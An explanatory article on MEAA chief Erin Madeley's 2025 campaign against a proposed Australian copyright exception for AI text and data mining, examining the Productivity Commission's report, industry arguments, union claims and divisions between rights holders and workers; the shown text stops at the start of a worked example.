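# Erin Madeley's opposition to a text and data mining copyright exception for AI training in Australia

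## The proposed exception and the case for it

Erin Madeley is the chief executive of the Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance (MEAA), the Australian union for journalists, performers and other creative workers. In 2025 Madeley campaigned against a text and data mining (TDM) exception to copyright law, which would have let companies train artificial intelligence (AI) on books, journalism, music and film without getting the owners' permission or paying them. A TDM exception covers copying for any kind of computer analysis, but its use for AI training made it controversial.

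The Productivity Commission, the Australian Government's independent research and advisory body on economic, social and environmental questions, publicly raised the idea of the exception. The Commission can recommend changes to the law but not make them. In December 2024 the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked it for five inquiries into raising productivity, whose growth in the decade to 2020 had been the slowest in 60 years. One inquiry covered data and digital technology. The Commission's interim report on it, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), came out on 5 August 2025, with comments due by 15 September. The government ruled the exception out in October, as Milicevic and Giles record in *Copyright and AI* (2025), but the arguments on both sides start from the interim report's five pages on copyright.

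### Copying, permission and fair dealing

To train a model, developers feed an algorithm very large amounts of data, examine the results and adjust the model to make it more accurate. The data often include digital copies of web pages, books, videos, images and music. Training requires copying each work, at least temporarily, so the Productivity Commission accepted that training on protected works requires the copyright holder's permission. This applies even if the finished model never reproduces the work. A model's outputs raise separate legal questions.

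Australian copyright law applies only to copying that happens in Australia. When a company trains a model in California, American law governs the training, even if Australians use the model.

Australian law allows some copying without permission, mainly through fair dealing. The use must serve a purpose listed in the Copyright Act, such as research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, reporting news, or giving a person with a disability access to the material. It must also be fair in the circumstances. For research or study, the Act lists five factors to weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, whether the user could have obtained the work within a reasonable time at an ordinary commercial price, the effect on the work's market or value, and how much of the work the user copied. The American doctrine of fair use has no closed list of purposes, so any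 kind of use can qualify if it is fair.

AI training is not on the Australian list. A model built for research might come under "research or study", but the Australian Law Reform Commission, the federal body that reviews legislation, doubted that this exception would cover much. In *Data and text mining* (2013), part of a longer report on copyright, it pointed out that mining may involve copying a whole dataset, which is more than the Act's "reasonable portion". It also thought the separate exception for temporary technical copies was unlikely to apply.

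The exception would have added text and data mining to the list of fair dealing purposes. Under current law, for example, a medical technology firm that wants to copy thousands of journal articles onto a server in Melbourne to train a diagnostic model needs licences, unless its copying counts as research or study. With the exception, the firm would only have had to show that its copying was fair. Because of this fairness test, the Productivity Commission wrote that the exception would not be a "blank cheque" for AI developers. It is hard to judge how much the test would have protected copyright holders, because the Commission left open which criteria would apply.

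### What the Commission put forward

The Productivity Commission used copyright as a case study in a chapter on AI regulation, where it argued that governments should adapt existing law and write AI-specific rules only as a last resort. It listed three options for copyright. Parliament could change nothing and leave copyright owners to enforce their rights, in court if necessary. Government could make licensing easier, for instance through collecting societies, which grant licences on behalf of many owners. Or Parliament could create the fair dealing exception.

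The Commission then asked whether copyright, including licensing, needed reform at all. It also asked how an exception would affect AI development and use in Australia, what costs and risks it would bring, whether it should be broad or cover only non-commercial uses, and whether legislation or a regulator should spell out which uses count as fair.

The Productivity Commission relied on the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Copyright and the Digital Economy* (2013), which recommended American-style fair use, under which courts would judge data mining. As a fallback, the report proposed a new fair dealing exception that included "incidental or technical use" among its purposes. The Productivity Commission turned to fair dealing because the government had indicated in 2017 that it was not inclined to adopt fair use.

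The 2013 recommendation rests on the theory of "non-expressive use". Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas. The Australian Law Reform Commission borrowed an example from American scholars, in which a program searches *Moby Dick* and finds that "whale" appears 1,119 times and "dinosaur" never. The program has copied the novel, but the count is a fact about the book, and nobody will read it instead of buying the book. On this view, the copying does not interfere with anything copyright exists to protect.

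The Productivity Commission quoted the sentence reporting "growing recognition" of this theory, but the conclusions that followed it in 2013 were more guarded. The Australian Law Reform Commission thought that a commercial purpose would generally count against fairness, and that an unlicensed use would be harder to defend if the owner offered a licence on reasonable terms. Both factors would generally have counted against a company that trained a commercial chatbot without taking up such a licence. Word counts are also a poor guide to systems that write prose. The Productivity Commission had already conceded this in *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024), where it called exceptions "more complicated" for generative AI, whose outputs may compete with the creators whose works were used to train it. Screenrights, which collects royalties for film and television, rejected the "non-expressive"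 passage outright in its *Submission in response to Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025) and argued that unlicensed mining by generative AI developers "unquestionably" infringes.

The Productivity Commission made a modest case for an exception. Large models were already available in Australia, and it thought an exception was unlikely to change that. Developers trained those models overseas, and it was unclear whether an exception would bring the training to Australia. There was also evidence that these developers were already using copyrighted material without consent. But the Commission wrote that an exception "could make a difference" to whether research institutions, medical technology firms and research service providers could build and train smaller models in Australia. These models are built for particular tasks and need much less computing power.

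The Commission did not estimate what that difference might be worth. The report's headline figure is a likely gain of more than 2.3% over ten years in multifactor productivity, a measure of output for a given amount of labour and capital. But that figure covers AI as a whole, and the Commission expected Australians to have AI with or without the exception, so presumably little of the gain depends on copyright law. The Copyright Agency, a collecting society that opposed the change, told its members in *PC TDM exception Q&A* that the Commission had cited no economic evidence that would support an exception.

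### Recommendation, proposal or question

Readers of the same five pages disagreed about whether the Commission had proposed an exception. The law firm HSF Kramer described it as a proposal in the title of *Australian Productivity Commission proposes text data mining exception to copyright infringement* (2025). The Copyright Agency had good reason to present the report as a threat, yet it told readers in *PC Interim Report on Harnessing Data and Digital Technology* (2025) that the report "does not make recommendations about copyright" and asks for feedback.

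The Copyright Agency was right that the Productivity Commission did not recommend an exception. None of the Commission's seven draft recommendations, three of which are on AI, concerns copyright, and it said it was "considering whether there is a case" for an exception. But it also asked for views on "the proposal to amend the Copyright Act", and asked how the exception should be implemented, a level of detail it gave to no other option. It is therefore fair to say that the Commission proposed an exception, if "proposed" means putting an idea forward for comment.

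The Australian Writers' Guild, which represents 2,600 writers for stage, screen and audio, rejected that distinction. Its *Supplementary submission to Productivity Commission 'Harnessing data and digital technology' Interim Report* (2025) describes a meeting with Commissioner Julie Abramson on 16 September 2025. By the Guild's account, the Commission opened by saying that it had not recommended an exception, and acknowledged that its history of advocating fair use might have suggested otherwise. The Guild replied that it was difficult to see how the report did not endorse one. The Guild argued that the Commission had presented the benefits of AI with little scrutiny and played down the harms. It said the Commission had also made the exception its only detailed case study, and that the only other options presented were a commercial exception or fair use, either of which would hurt writers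 more.

That last complaint is partly mistaken, since the Commission's list included no change and better licensing, and it discussed licensing separately. The Australian Writers' Guild itself reported that the Commission's side of the meeting was "intensely focused" on how a licensing scheme might work. The Guild's suspicion that the Commission leaned towards an exception is better supported. In 2024, under the heading "Australia should reconsider TDM arrangements", the Productivity Commission had written that clear rules allowing mining for AI training would be "a major boost" to local AI development. Stephen King, one of the two commissioners on the 2025 inquiry, had also worked on that paper. The Guild also reported being told that the Commission had not analysed the copyright issues in detail because this was not a copyright inquiry. It answered that a body suggesting such a change should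 have done the analysis first, which seems right.

### The technology sector's case

Business groups had asked for an exception before the interim report appeared. In June 2025, the Business Council of Australia, which lobbies for the country's largest employers, called on the government in *Accelerating Australia's AI Agenda* (2025) to create one by mid-2027. It wanted ministers to move the work to the industry department from the Attorney-General's Department, which in its view looked at potential harms and neglected opportunity. "Reform is critical and work will go offshore if we don't fix it," the Council wrote. It cited the European Union, where an exception covers commercial mining but lets rights holders opt out, and predicted that Britain would follow. Britain has not done so, and Stephens reports in *Copyright and AI Training* that the UK government dropped the opt-out exception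 as its preferred option in March 2026.

The best-known advocate was Scott Farquhar, co-founder of the software company Atlassian and chair of the Tech Council of Australia, which represents local start-ups and global technology companies. He told a television interviewer in August 2025 that AI mining was "probably illegal under Australian law" and that this "hurts a lot of investment", according to The Guardian's *Scott Farquhar thinks Australia should let AI train for free* (2025). His moral argument depended on what people do with the result. He said it would be a problem if someone used his intellectual property to compete directly with him, but fair if they used all the world's software to help people write better software. The same article listed Google and Meta among the companies wanting an exception. Google had already told the Australian Law Reform Commission in 2013 that mining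 benefits the public whether a university or a private company does it. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, argued at the time that limiting an exception to non-commercial work would force commercial researchers to duplicate effort.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was less specific. In *AI in Australia* (2025), it asked the government to "update and modernise copyright law to accelerate AI development". This request is one line in a table of barriers and does not mention a TDM exception. The document's ten-point action plan does not include copyright.

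Supporters often said they wanted legal certainty. The software industry body BSA told the government in December 2025 that current law may hinder AI development without an explicit exception, according to its summary of the submission (BSA, 2025). But there was little doubt about the legality of commercial training in Australia. Farquhar thought it was probably illegal, and Screenrights was certain it was. The companies lacked permission, which a fair dealing exception would have given them conditionally. Wolters Kluwer's *Australia's Productivity Commission proposes fair dealing for text and data mining*, an analysis on the publisher's copyright blog, warned that without detailed guidance nobody would know which uses were fair, and that in a country with little litigation it "might take decades" to find out. The analysis suggested that a specific exception with clear limits, as in the EU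 and Britain, might work better.

The investment argument is larger and harder to test. Southern Cross University reported Farquhar's claim that an exception would bring in "billions of dollars" from abroad. The music rights organisation APRA AMCOS (2026) reported that by June 2026 he was calling it "impossible" to train AI in Australia. Copyright matters to some investors, and Pinsent Masons, a law firm, counts it as an important factor for data-centre operators, alongside energy prices, land and network connections. The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia*, written by the chief executive of Good Ancestors, said AI companies were looking at Australia for training their most advanced models outside the United States, and that copyright was a "time-sensitive blocker". The article promoted a permit scheme that would avoid a TDM exception, so its claim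 about investment is not necessarily a reason to adopt one.

The Wolters Kluwer analysis countered that if copyright decided where companies train, they would already have moved to Japan or Singapore, which have the most extensive exceptions. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in Sydney that the company planned to stay in Australia whatever the country decided, although keeping a presence there is a smaller commitment than training models there. No one in the debate gave a figure for investment that Australia had lost because of copyright alone.

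Perhaps the best argument for the exception is that large models are trained abroad anyway. The Productivity Commission reasoned in 2024 that if generative AI threatens creative work, it will probably do so whether or not developers use Australian data, because Australians will import models trained under foreign exceptions. Strict rules at home would then burden local developers while doing little to protect local artists. This is a serious point, but it also means that Australia does not need an exception to have large models, so the case for one depends on its value to the small developers.

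For them the obstacle is partly practical. The Productivity Commission noted that finding and paying the owner of every work in a training set would be a substantial task and might need new collecting bodies. The Wolters Kluwer analysis also noted that a developer scraping many websites had no single place to buy a licence. It expressed doubt that this justified free commercial use, since a firm expecting high value from a small model might well find the fees worth paying. It suggested that the government consider a one-stop licensing scheme, and described an exception for non-commercial research as more reasonable.

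## Madeley's case against the exception

Madeley argued that AI companies had already taken Australian work without permission or payment, and that a TDM exception would make this legal. She also argued that the proceeds would go overseas, that AI trained on the work would replace the people who made it, and that journalism and Australian culture would suffer.

Madeley made this case mainly in press statements between July and October 2025. The statements combine quotations from her with unsigned MEAA text, and several of the union's demands appear only in the unsigned text.

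### Is it theft?

On 30 July 2025, six days before the interim report, MEAA published *Government urged to act on AI and stop theft* (2025). In it Madeley said companies like Meta, which had US$165 billion in revenue the year before, should pay for the "creative assets, works, and ideas" they were using. "That's theft – plain and simple," she said. She repeated the passage in MEAA's reply to the interim report, *Productivity Commission's shortsighted recommendations are a blueprint for theft* (2025), except that the companies now owed money for what they "have stolen". She had made the accusation before the Commission raised its idea. In 2024 she used almost the same words and called the practice the "biggest corporate swindle in history", according to HRD's *Australia urged to tax businesses replacing workers with AI*.

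This is inaccurate as a statement of Australian law. Theft generally means dishonestly taking property and intending to deprive the owner of it permanently, and a novelist still has the novel after a company copies it. The legal term is copyright infringement, the term Screenrights used when it made a similar complaint. For models trained in the United States, whether the copying was infringement depended on American law, and American courts were still working that out when Madeley spoke. Jenny Morris, chair of the music rights body APRA, counted more than 30 cases under way there, in a statement in ScreenHub's *'Creative theft'* (2025).

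Madeley was campaigning, and she used "theft" in its everyday sense of taking something valuable without paying. The word fits best where developers used pirated copies. Shortly before submissions to the Commission closed, the AI company Anthropic settled an American class action over pirated books. Michael Davis, a law researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, wrote in a commentary for the university (2025) that damages could have exceeded US$900 billion, against annual revenue of $5 billion.

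A bigger difficulty is that Madeley used "theft" for several things. She said that companies had "scraped and faked" Australian voices, music and artwork. Copyright protects recordings and paintings, but not the sound of a speaker's voice, a painter's style or ideas. Madeley nevertheless included ideas in what she said Meta should pay for. AI companies could therefore obey the Copyright Act and still do some of what she called theft, so MEAA needed other laws to deal with it.

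### Wealth moving overseas

Madeley compared AI developers to offshore miners, who pay taxes and royalties to extract Australia's natural resources. She said in July that the "technology titans" mining creative work should pay too. In MEAA's *Government must resist the demands of Big Tech on AI*, a statement issued before the government's August economic roundtable, she called for safeguards to "stop the transfer of the nation's creative assets to foreign big tech companies". In the statement's unsigned text, MEAA made the same point about the exception, writing that rolling back copyright would transfer resources from Australian creatives to mostly foreign companies "with no chance of compensation".

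"No chance" is too strong, because the exception would have covered only fair uses, so owners could still have sued over unfair ones. But the Commission had not said what would count as fair, so MEAA had no particular reason to rely on that limit.

It is less clear that the gains would have gone to foreign companies. The Productivity Commission had small Australian developers in mind, while the Copyright Agency told its members that the push for an exception came mainly from multinational technology companies, as part of a global strategy. Both could be true. A company that trains in California gains little from an Australian exception unless it moves some training to Australia, as the exception's supporters hoped. The transfer of wealth Madeley described would therefore have been largest if the exception had worked as they promised.

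There is some testimony that the exception would not have worked. CISAC (2025), the international confederation of authors' societies, told the Commission that broad exceptions in Japan and Singapore had brought neither country additional AI investment. This is weak evidence, because CISAC campaigns against such exceptions, based the claim on its contacts with officials of the two governments, and gave no figures.

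Madeley also described the AI models as "exceedingly profitable". In 2025 this was wrong about some of the companies she had in mind. Davis pointed out that Anthropic and other AI-only companies made no profit, and that Meta's US$165 billion in revenue came almost entirely from advertising. He thought that paying for training material might be "a potentially insurmountable barrier" to making generative AI commercially viable, but did not think this obliged publishers and artists to work for free. If he was right about the barrier, creators could have collected much less than one might expect from Meta's revenue.

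### Jobs, journalism and culture

Madeley said before the roundtable that creative industries contributed more than $60 billion to the economy and employed more than 280,000 people, and that "all of this is exposed to being displaced by AI if unchecked." These figures measure the size of the whole sector, not forecast losses. A global study that CISAC commissioned in 2024 estimated that generative AI would put 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue at risk by 2028, with a combined loss of €22 billion over five years. CISAC had an interest in a high estimate, but these percentages are still far below Madeley's "all of this".

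Madeley gave examples of displacement that had already begun. She said that ChatGPT was "substituting the work of our journalists" and that radio programs had used AI clones as hosts without telling their audiences. Steph Crothers, a voice actor, told ScreenHub that AI voice-overs had cost her and many others income. Madeley's most detailed example was News Corp, which she said was pushing all its journalists through mandatory AI training. They were learning to "take on a persona" and write in another person's style. They were also learning to use a program called Story Cutter, which Madeley said was meant to replace human subeditors. She expected such tools to "pull up the ladder" on younger journalists, who would have fewer chances to learn the work.

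That is a plausible account of how newsroom jobs disappear, but refusing the exception would not by itself have saved these jobs. Story Cutter would threaten subeditors just as much if its makers had licensed every article in its training data, and Australian employers could still buy AI that foreign companies had trained abroad.

Displacement matters to whether the copying is fair. The effect on a work's market already counts when the copying is for research or study, and it would probably have counted for data mining too. Davis cited a draft report in which the US Copyright Office said training is likely to go beyond fair use where the output competes with the works used in training. CISAC quoted the office's rejection of the idea that training is "non-expressive". The office said language models absorb how writers select and arrange words, which it called "the essence of linguistic expression".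 Madeley's evidence on jobs is therefore a reason to doubt that commercial training would be fair.

In *Unions and media bosses align on protecting creative workers and their industries*, published by the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) on 7 August 2025, Madeley said that Australia had to stop AI platforms scraping journalists' work if it wanted a place where "ideas can be tested in the public domain". Otherwise, she said, "investment in journalism and creative content will be at more risk". The reasoning is that publishers need readers or licence fees to recover the cost of reporting, and an AI system that answers from that reporting can take away readers without paying fees. Davis added that AI developers would suffer too, since their models need a supply of good journalism.

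MEAA's account of an earlier payment scheme supports this but also shows its limits. Google and Meta had paid Australian publishers for content under the News Media Bargaining Code. In a submission on news funding, MEAA wrote that publishers had made hundreds of journalists redundant as the money ran out, and that Nine Entertainment cut 200 jobs in 2024 after its deal with Meta ended. Payments from technology companies can evidently support journalists' jobs, but only while the companies keep paying. MEAA also wrote that newspaper publishing employment had fallen by nearly 60% over 20 years, and most of that fall must have happened before ChatGPT existed.

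### Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property

MEAA's argument about culture was most specific on Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP), the stories, designs, songs, knowledge and other heritage of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples. In MEAA (2024), Madeley said that AI users had copied First Nations artists' styles in "copycat works" without the artists' permission and without telling buyers. MEAA called for legal recognition of ICIP in *Copyright protections a first step in protecting workers from AI theft* (October 2025) because AI systems risked misappropriating cultural knowledge, art, stories, music and performance traditions. MEAA put this passage in quotation marks but did not name the speaker.

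Copyright is poorly suited to protecting Indigenous heritage. It usually belongs to identifiable authors and expires some decades after they die, while much Indigenous heritage is very old and belongs to communities. An Aboriginal painter owns the copyright in a new painting, but the painter's community may have no copyright in the traditional designs the painting draws on. Keeping the Copyright Act as it was would not protect those designs, so on this point MEAA was asking for a new right.

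Leah Flanagan, director of the National Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Music Office, told ScreenHub that the Productivity Commission had called for firm action against fake Indigenous art in 2022 but now seemed content with "the digital theft of ICIP" in songs and music.

### The survey

Madeley's July statement accompanied a survey of more than 700 actors, crew members, musicians, journalists and other workers. The main results below come from MEAA's release and *Musicians, actors, writers call for protection from AI*, Dudley-Nicholson's report for the AAP news agency.

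| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Technology companies should have to pay for the work they train on | 94% (78% strongly agreed) |
| Government should do more to regulate AI | 93% (69% strongly agreed) |
| Extremely or moderately concerned about job losses | more than 80% |
| Did not know whether anyone had trained AI on their work | more than half |
| Had consented and received payment | 3% |
| Had neither consented nor received payment | 78% of those who said AI developers had used their work, image or voice |

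The 78% figure applies to less than half of the sample, because more than half of respondents did not know whether AI developers had used their work. At most about 39% of all respondents can have said that a developer used their work without consent or payment. Respondents had limited means of knowing, since developers often do not disclose what they train on.

MEAA did not explain in its release how it had recruited respondents or give its exact questions, though it offered copies of the survey report on request. Buckley described the respondents as union members in *Media union calls for AI taxes for firms scraping Australian content*. If MEAA invited its members to take part, those most worried about AI were probably the most likely to answer. Wording could matter too, because a question containing "steal" would push people towards yes. In MEAA's release, respondents wanted companies to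 pay for "the work they steal", and in Dudley-Nicholson's report for the work they "used".

MEAA's survey cannot estimate what Australian creative workers as a whole think. It also cannot measure how much creative work companies took or how many jobs AI eliminated. By comparison, the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, which includes a section on its method, uses a broadly representative sample of 1,004 British journalists and can therefore estimate what the whole profession thinks.

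The survey is decent evidence that Madeley was speaking for the people who answered. Since 94% favoured payment, there would still be a majority even if the sample were fairly biased. But the published results contain nothing about a TDM exception, and the survey came out before the interim report. Respondents' top concern was misinformation, ahead of the loss of human creativity and the theft of work. Misinformation had also come first in MEAA's 2024 survey of 394 people, which Dudley-Nicholson covered in *Actors, writers, voice artists call for urgent AI laws*. Copyright law does little about misinformation, which may partly explain why Madeley kept asking for a wider AI law.

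### Productivity, wages and regulation

MEAA submitted its formal reply to the Commission, *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report*, on 15 September 2025. The union said the submission mostly concerned the draft recommendations on AI regulation and access to data. The submission also disputed the Commission's reason for caring about productivity, which was that it is the main driver of higher wages and living standards. MEAA called the assumption that higher productivity "trickles down" to real wages "increasingly tenuous".

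The Commission expected AI to raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over ten years, as Pollock (2025) reported in *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption*. Workers have little reason to give up copyright protection for such gains if they do not share in them.

The best-known evidence on MEAA's side at the time came from another union, the Shop, Distributive and Allied Employees' Association, which commissioned the McKell Institute's *Achieving the Productivity Promise* (2025). It calculated that retail productivity had risen by 26% since 2007 while retail workers' real wages had fallen by more than 1%. However, *Productivity and real wages* (2022), by the employers' association Ai Group, compared the two measures over almost 25 years and concluded that they "track each other very closely", apart from some shorter divergences. The Australian Government's *Annual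 Wage Review submission* (2026) also called productivity "key to driving real wages growth over the long term".

These findings are compatible. Ai Group was describing an average over a long period, and wages in one industry can fall behind even when the average keeps up, for instance because the gains go to customers as lower prices or to owners as profit. The evidence supports the narrow claim that a national productivity gain does not guarantee any benefit to a particular group of workers, least of all those who lose their jobs, but not the general claim that productivity and wages have diverged. Madeley was closer to the narrow claim when she said in July that government would have to intervene to make sure the benefits of AI "filter down and are shared with Australian workers".

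MEAA and the Commission disagreed more directly on regulation. The Commission treated AI-specific rules as a last resort. It also wanted the government to pause work on "mandatory guardrails", a set of proposed obligations for high-risk AI, until it had looked for gaps in existing law, according to Allens' *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025). MEAA rejected the pause and said that safeguards on transparency, labelling and legal liability were "urgently needed". In 2024, when the government consulted on three ways of introducing the guardrails, MEAA chose a single AI Act for the whole economy and called the alternatives "slower" and "piecemeal".

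Some of MEAA's complaints are about the kind of legal gap the Commission wanted to look for first. No existing law required AI developers to tell a songwriter that they had trained on her songs. MEAA could reasonably reply that it had already found the gap, and that developers would keep copying work without paying for it while the review went on.

### What Madeley wanted instead

MEAA set out its demands in *Big Tech agreement to 'Stop Creative Theft' a win for media* on 22 August 2025, the day the Tech Council agreed to talks about payment. The unsigned list asked for an AI Act, ICIP protections, disclosure of training data, labels on AI-made content, a levy on large AI companies, and laws against making digital replicas of workers without their consent. MEAA's *Submission to the Economic Reform Roundtable* (2025) had also asked for an AI regulator, compulsory payment for training content,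 and privacy reform to stop companies training on personal data without genuine consent. Separately from the levy, MEAA proposed a tax on employers that replace workers with AI.

In practice, disclosure comes before most of the others, because writers cannot ask a company for payment unless they know it copied their work. Madeley sometimes conflated disclosure with labelling, as when she said that without labels on AI content, creators had "no way of knowing whether their work has been stolen". A label identifies a song as machine-made without showing musicians which recordings the machine was trained on. According to Pursuit's *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity*, the European Union's AI Act does require disclosure, but only of the top 10 per cent of training data. A similar rule in Australia might well miss a freelance illustrator with a small website.

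The most serious objection to Madeley's case is that refusing the exception brings no payment for training done overseas. The levy was MEAA's closest answer to this. MEAA acknowledged the problem in its August reply to the interim report, complaining that nobody discussing AI regulation had considered how to compensate workers for work that overseas developers had taken.

Refusing the exception still had some value to Madeley's members, because developers who trained AI in Australia, including the small ones the Commission wanted to help, would continue to need a licence. But it could not make Meta pay for copying done in the United States. To be paid for that copying, Australian creators would have to rely on American courts or voluntary deals, or Australia would have to charge the companies in some other way.

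A levy could do this, because a government can tax business done in Australia regardless of where the training took place. The government has since proposed a similar levy for news, set at 2.5% of the digital advertising revenue of large technology companies that fail to reach deals with Australian media organisations (Patterson and Ahern, 2026, *Labor finalises proposed news tax on tech giants*). An AI levy might instead take a share of Australian subscription revenue, and nobody would have to prove which works a model was trained on.

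MEAA's slogan was "consent, compensation and control", but a levy provides only compensation. It would not let an author stop companies from training on her books. Parliament could combine a levy with a TDM exception, so that companies trained without permission and paid afterwards. That would meet Madeley's complaint about payment but override her complaint about consent. MEAA also gave no rate for the levy in its list, and did not explain how the money would reach the journalists, actors and musicians on whose behalf it had asked for it.

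## Allied creative bodies and the question of who gets paid

Many other Australian creative organisations opposed the exception and agreed with Madeley that AI companies should ask permission and pay. They disagreed about who should negotiate the payment and who should receive it. This disagreement mattered little while they were all attacking the Productivity Commission's idea, but it divided them within three weeks of the interim report.

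### Separate campaigns against one proposal

The unions and the screen guilds responded separately on 7 August 2025, two days after the interim report. The ACTU, the national confederation of trade unions, quoted Madeley in its release. ACTU assistant secretary Joseph Mitchell said that workers whose output improves a model "deserve to be paid and share in the success of that model". The ACTU said that unions and media employers were aligned, but it quoted only union officials, so they shared a position rather than a joint campaign.

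The Australian Writers' Guild (AWG) and its royalty collecting society issued a joint statement, *Creative workers reject proposed Text and Data Mining (TDM) exceptions* (2025). Seven other screen bodies, representing cinematographers, directors, composers, designers, editors and voice actors, endorsed it. MEAA, which also represents performers and crew, did not. That need not mean it disagreed, since the AWG had brought together guilds and collecting societies, and MEAA is a union with its own campaign.

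The Guild's main objection was that creators would have to go to court to find out whether a use was fair. Its president, Peter Mattessi, called it "farcical to suggest any of us can afford to sue Google". The Australian Screen Industry Guilds (2025) developed this objection in a joint submission to the Commission on 15 September, the day MEAA lodged a separate one. They argued that the existing fairness factors would weigh against commercial AI training, because companies copy whole works for profit and then compete with the people who made them. If that is right, the exception would have legalised little commercial training, but the guilds said a playwright who earns $17,000 for six months' work could never afford to prove that a use was unfair.

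They proposed a free forum for infringement claims, where an AI company that refused to disclose its training data would lose by default. They also wanted artists to have a moral right against the use of their work for training. Moral rights belong to the creator personally, so this one could have helped writers who had sold their copyright.

The music industry made a more commercial argument. On 29 September, ARIA (2025), the Australian Recording Industry Association, and its sister licensing body PPCA said the hundreds of existing AI licensing deals showed that the law worked. Annabelle Herd, who runs both bodies, said an exception "or any form of compulsory licence" would mean tearing up these agreements. This is an exaggeration, because an Australian exception would not cancel a contract for training in California. But it would threaten future Australian deals, because a company that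 can legally copy for free has much less reason to buy a licence.

ARIA also noted that the United States attracted US$109.1 billion in AI investment in 2024 without a TDM exception. The comparison is weak because American developers claim that fair use permits their training.

APRA AMCOS, which represents more than 128,000 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, likewise argued that the existing licensing framework worked, according to Beat Magazine's *‘Other nations are watching’*. Lucy Hayward, chief executive of the Australian Society of Authors, said in The Nightly's *AI copyright laws to protect creatives from data mining* that authors should have "the right to say yes or no" and fair compensation if they agreed.

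These bodies differed over how far the law should intervene in licensing. The screen guilds had suggested a statutory royalty, which would make payment a legal requirement, while ARIA opposed all compulsory licensing. The guilds also demanded consent, so they presumably did not want companies to copy first and pay later, but a statutory scheme would still have given owners less control over price than ARIA wanted.

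Joint action became more common in 2026. In March, ARIA, APRA AMCOS, the Copyright Agency, the Guild's collecting society and several media companies supported an event at Parliament House to promote licensing (ARIA, *Australia's creative and media sectors unite at Parliament House*, 2026). By July, an open letter against weakening copyright had more than 7,000 signatures (AdNews, *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech's copyright violations*, 2026). A joint campaign by arts, screen and media groups followed in November (O'Sullivan, *Not AI's to Take*, 2026).

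### The "breakthrough" with the Tech Council

The dispute among the allies began at the government's Economic Reform Roundtable, a three-day meeting in Canberra. Late on Wednesday 20 August 2025, ACTU secretary Sally McManus and Tech Council chair Scott Farquhar found common ground on paying for training material. Shteyman's *Arts sector poised to benefit from AI content deal* reports that McManus announced a breakthrough the next day. She described it as an agreement to give "a real good go" to finding a model that would pay people for what they produced.

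Madeley went much further in MEAA's release on Friday, saying, "Finally, the technology industry has agreed to stop the theft." The union also welcomed the companies' "willingness to pay" in the release.

The Tech Council had not agreed to either. Its chief executive, Damian Kassabgi, had already said that the way forward "has not been determined or agreed". When an interviewer asked him on the Friday whether technology companies would pay for training material, he said it was "too early to answer that question". McManus called the talks a starting step that day and accepted that it was too early to say how compensation would work. These statements appear in The Guardian's *ACTU claims of agreement with tech firms over training AI dismissed* (2025).

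According to the ACTU statement quoted by Information Age, the two sides agreed to look for a copyright solution that would let companies train AI in Australia, with "appropriate protections for creators". The ACTU could read this as a promise to discuss payment, and the Tech Council as a promise to discuss changing the law. They set no price, and the companies did not promise to stop copying in the meantime. The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, described the outcome more accurately than Madeley did when he said people had got "a little bit closer together", according to AdNews' *Unions to negotiate with freebooting AI scrapers* (2025).

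Copyright owners were alarmed. Herd told The Guardian she wondered how anyone could reach an agreement "without copyright holders at the table". The Australian Society of Authors and the Copyright Agency said in a joint statement that AI companies should get access through licences. Capital Brief's *News Corp discredits AI payment talks between ACTU, Tech Council* quotes News Corp Australia calling the Copyright Act "a strong framework that requires no change".

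Their suspicion was reasonable. The ACTU owned no songs or newspaper archives to license, but it could influence a Labor government, and a payment scheme that satisfied the unions might have made it politically easier for ministers to take away the owners' right to refuse. McManus had also told reporters, when discussing AI regulation, that she cared more about a fair outcome than about a specific mechanism. The mechanism matters a great deal to copyright owners, because they have little power to bargain over price without the right to refuse.

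The talks do not appear to have produced a payment model. In June 2026, Farquhar was still saying that nobody could train AI in Australia without a deal with every recording artist on earth, a claim Herd dismissed in ARIA (2026).

In 2026, AI companies offered to pay into a fund for creative workers each year and invest heavily in data centres in return for a TDM exception, according to The Lawyer Mag's *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*. News Corp's Michael Miller did not accept that a fund was workable and told the companies to negotiate directly with owners. Josephine Johnston, the Copyright Agency's chief executive, objected that creators would come to depend on government priorities and "tech sector largesse".

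### Owners and workers

Rights holders and MEAA both wanted AI companies to pay, but licence fees go to whoever owns the copyright, and many of Madeley's members own none. A camera operator has no copyright in the film, and a session musician has often given up any rights for a single fee. In MEAA's *Media and creative workers call for new laws to enforce remuneration rights* (2026), Madeley said that creators were "often locked into one-off fees" while other companies took the continuing profits.

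MEAA gave examples in its submission to the government, *National Cultural Policy* (2026). In 2024 Microsoft made a $10 million deal with the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, which offered the authors no additional payment. News Corp and Australian Associated Press also made deals with AI companies, and MEAA said their journalists received no compensation. ARIA had cited the News Corp deal as evidence that the system worked, and it evidently did work for News Corp, which owned the articles.

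News Corp had said that the Copyright Act ensures that the copyright sector "and workers are compensated". For a staff reporter, that compensation is the salary. This arrangement is defensible because the publisher pays the reporter even if a story earns nothing, and licensing income can help keep a newsroom open. But many reporters agreed to their salaries before they or their employers expected the articles to train a competing product, and reporters who have since left the company may not benefit at all.

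The Writers' Guild is closer to the rights holders on this question because many of its members keep some rights. Its collecting society has distributed more than $33 million to screenwriters and other authors since it began, according to the Australian Screen Industry Guilds. A screenwriter might therefore earn something from an AI licence, while the crew who filmed the script would not.

Rights holders often speak of "artists" when the owner is a company. Herd said in July 2026 that "the artist decides what their work is worth and who may use it" (ARIA, 2026). That is true of a musician who owns her recordings, but if she has assigned them to a label, her contract determines whether she has any say.

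### One journalist, three ways to pay

Suppose a newspaper employs 100 journalists and licenses its archive to an AI company for $1 million a year. One staff reporter has written hundreds of the articles.

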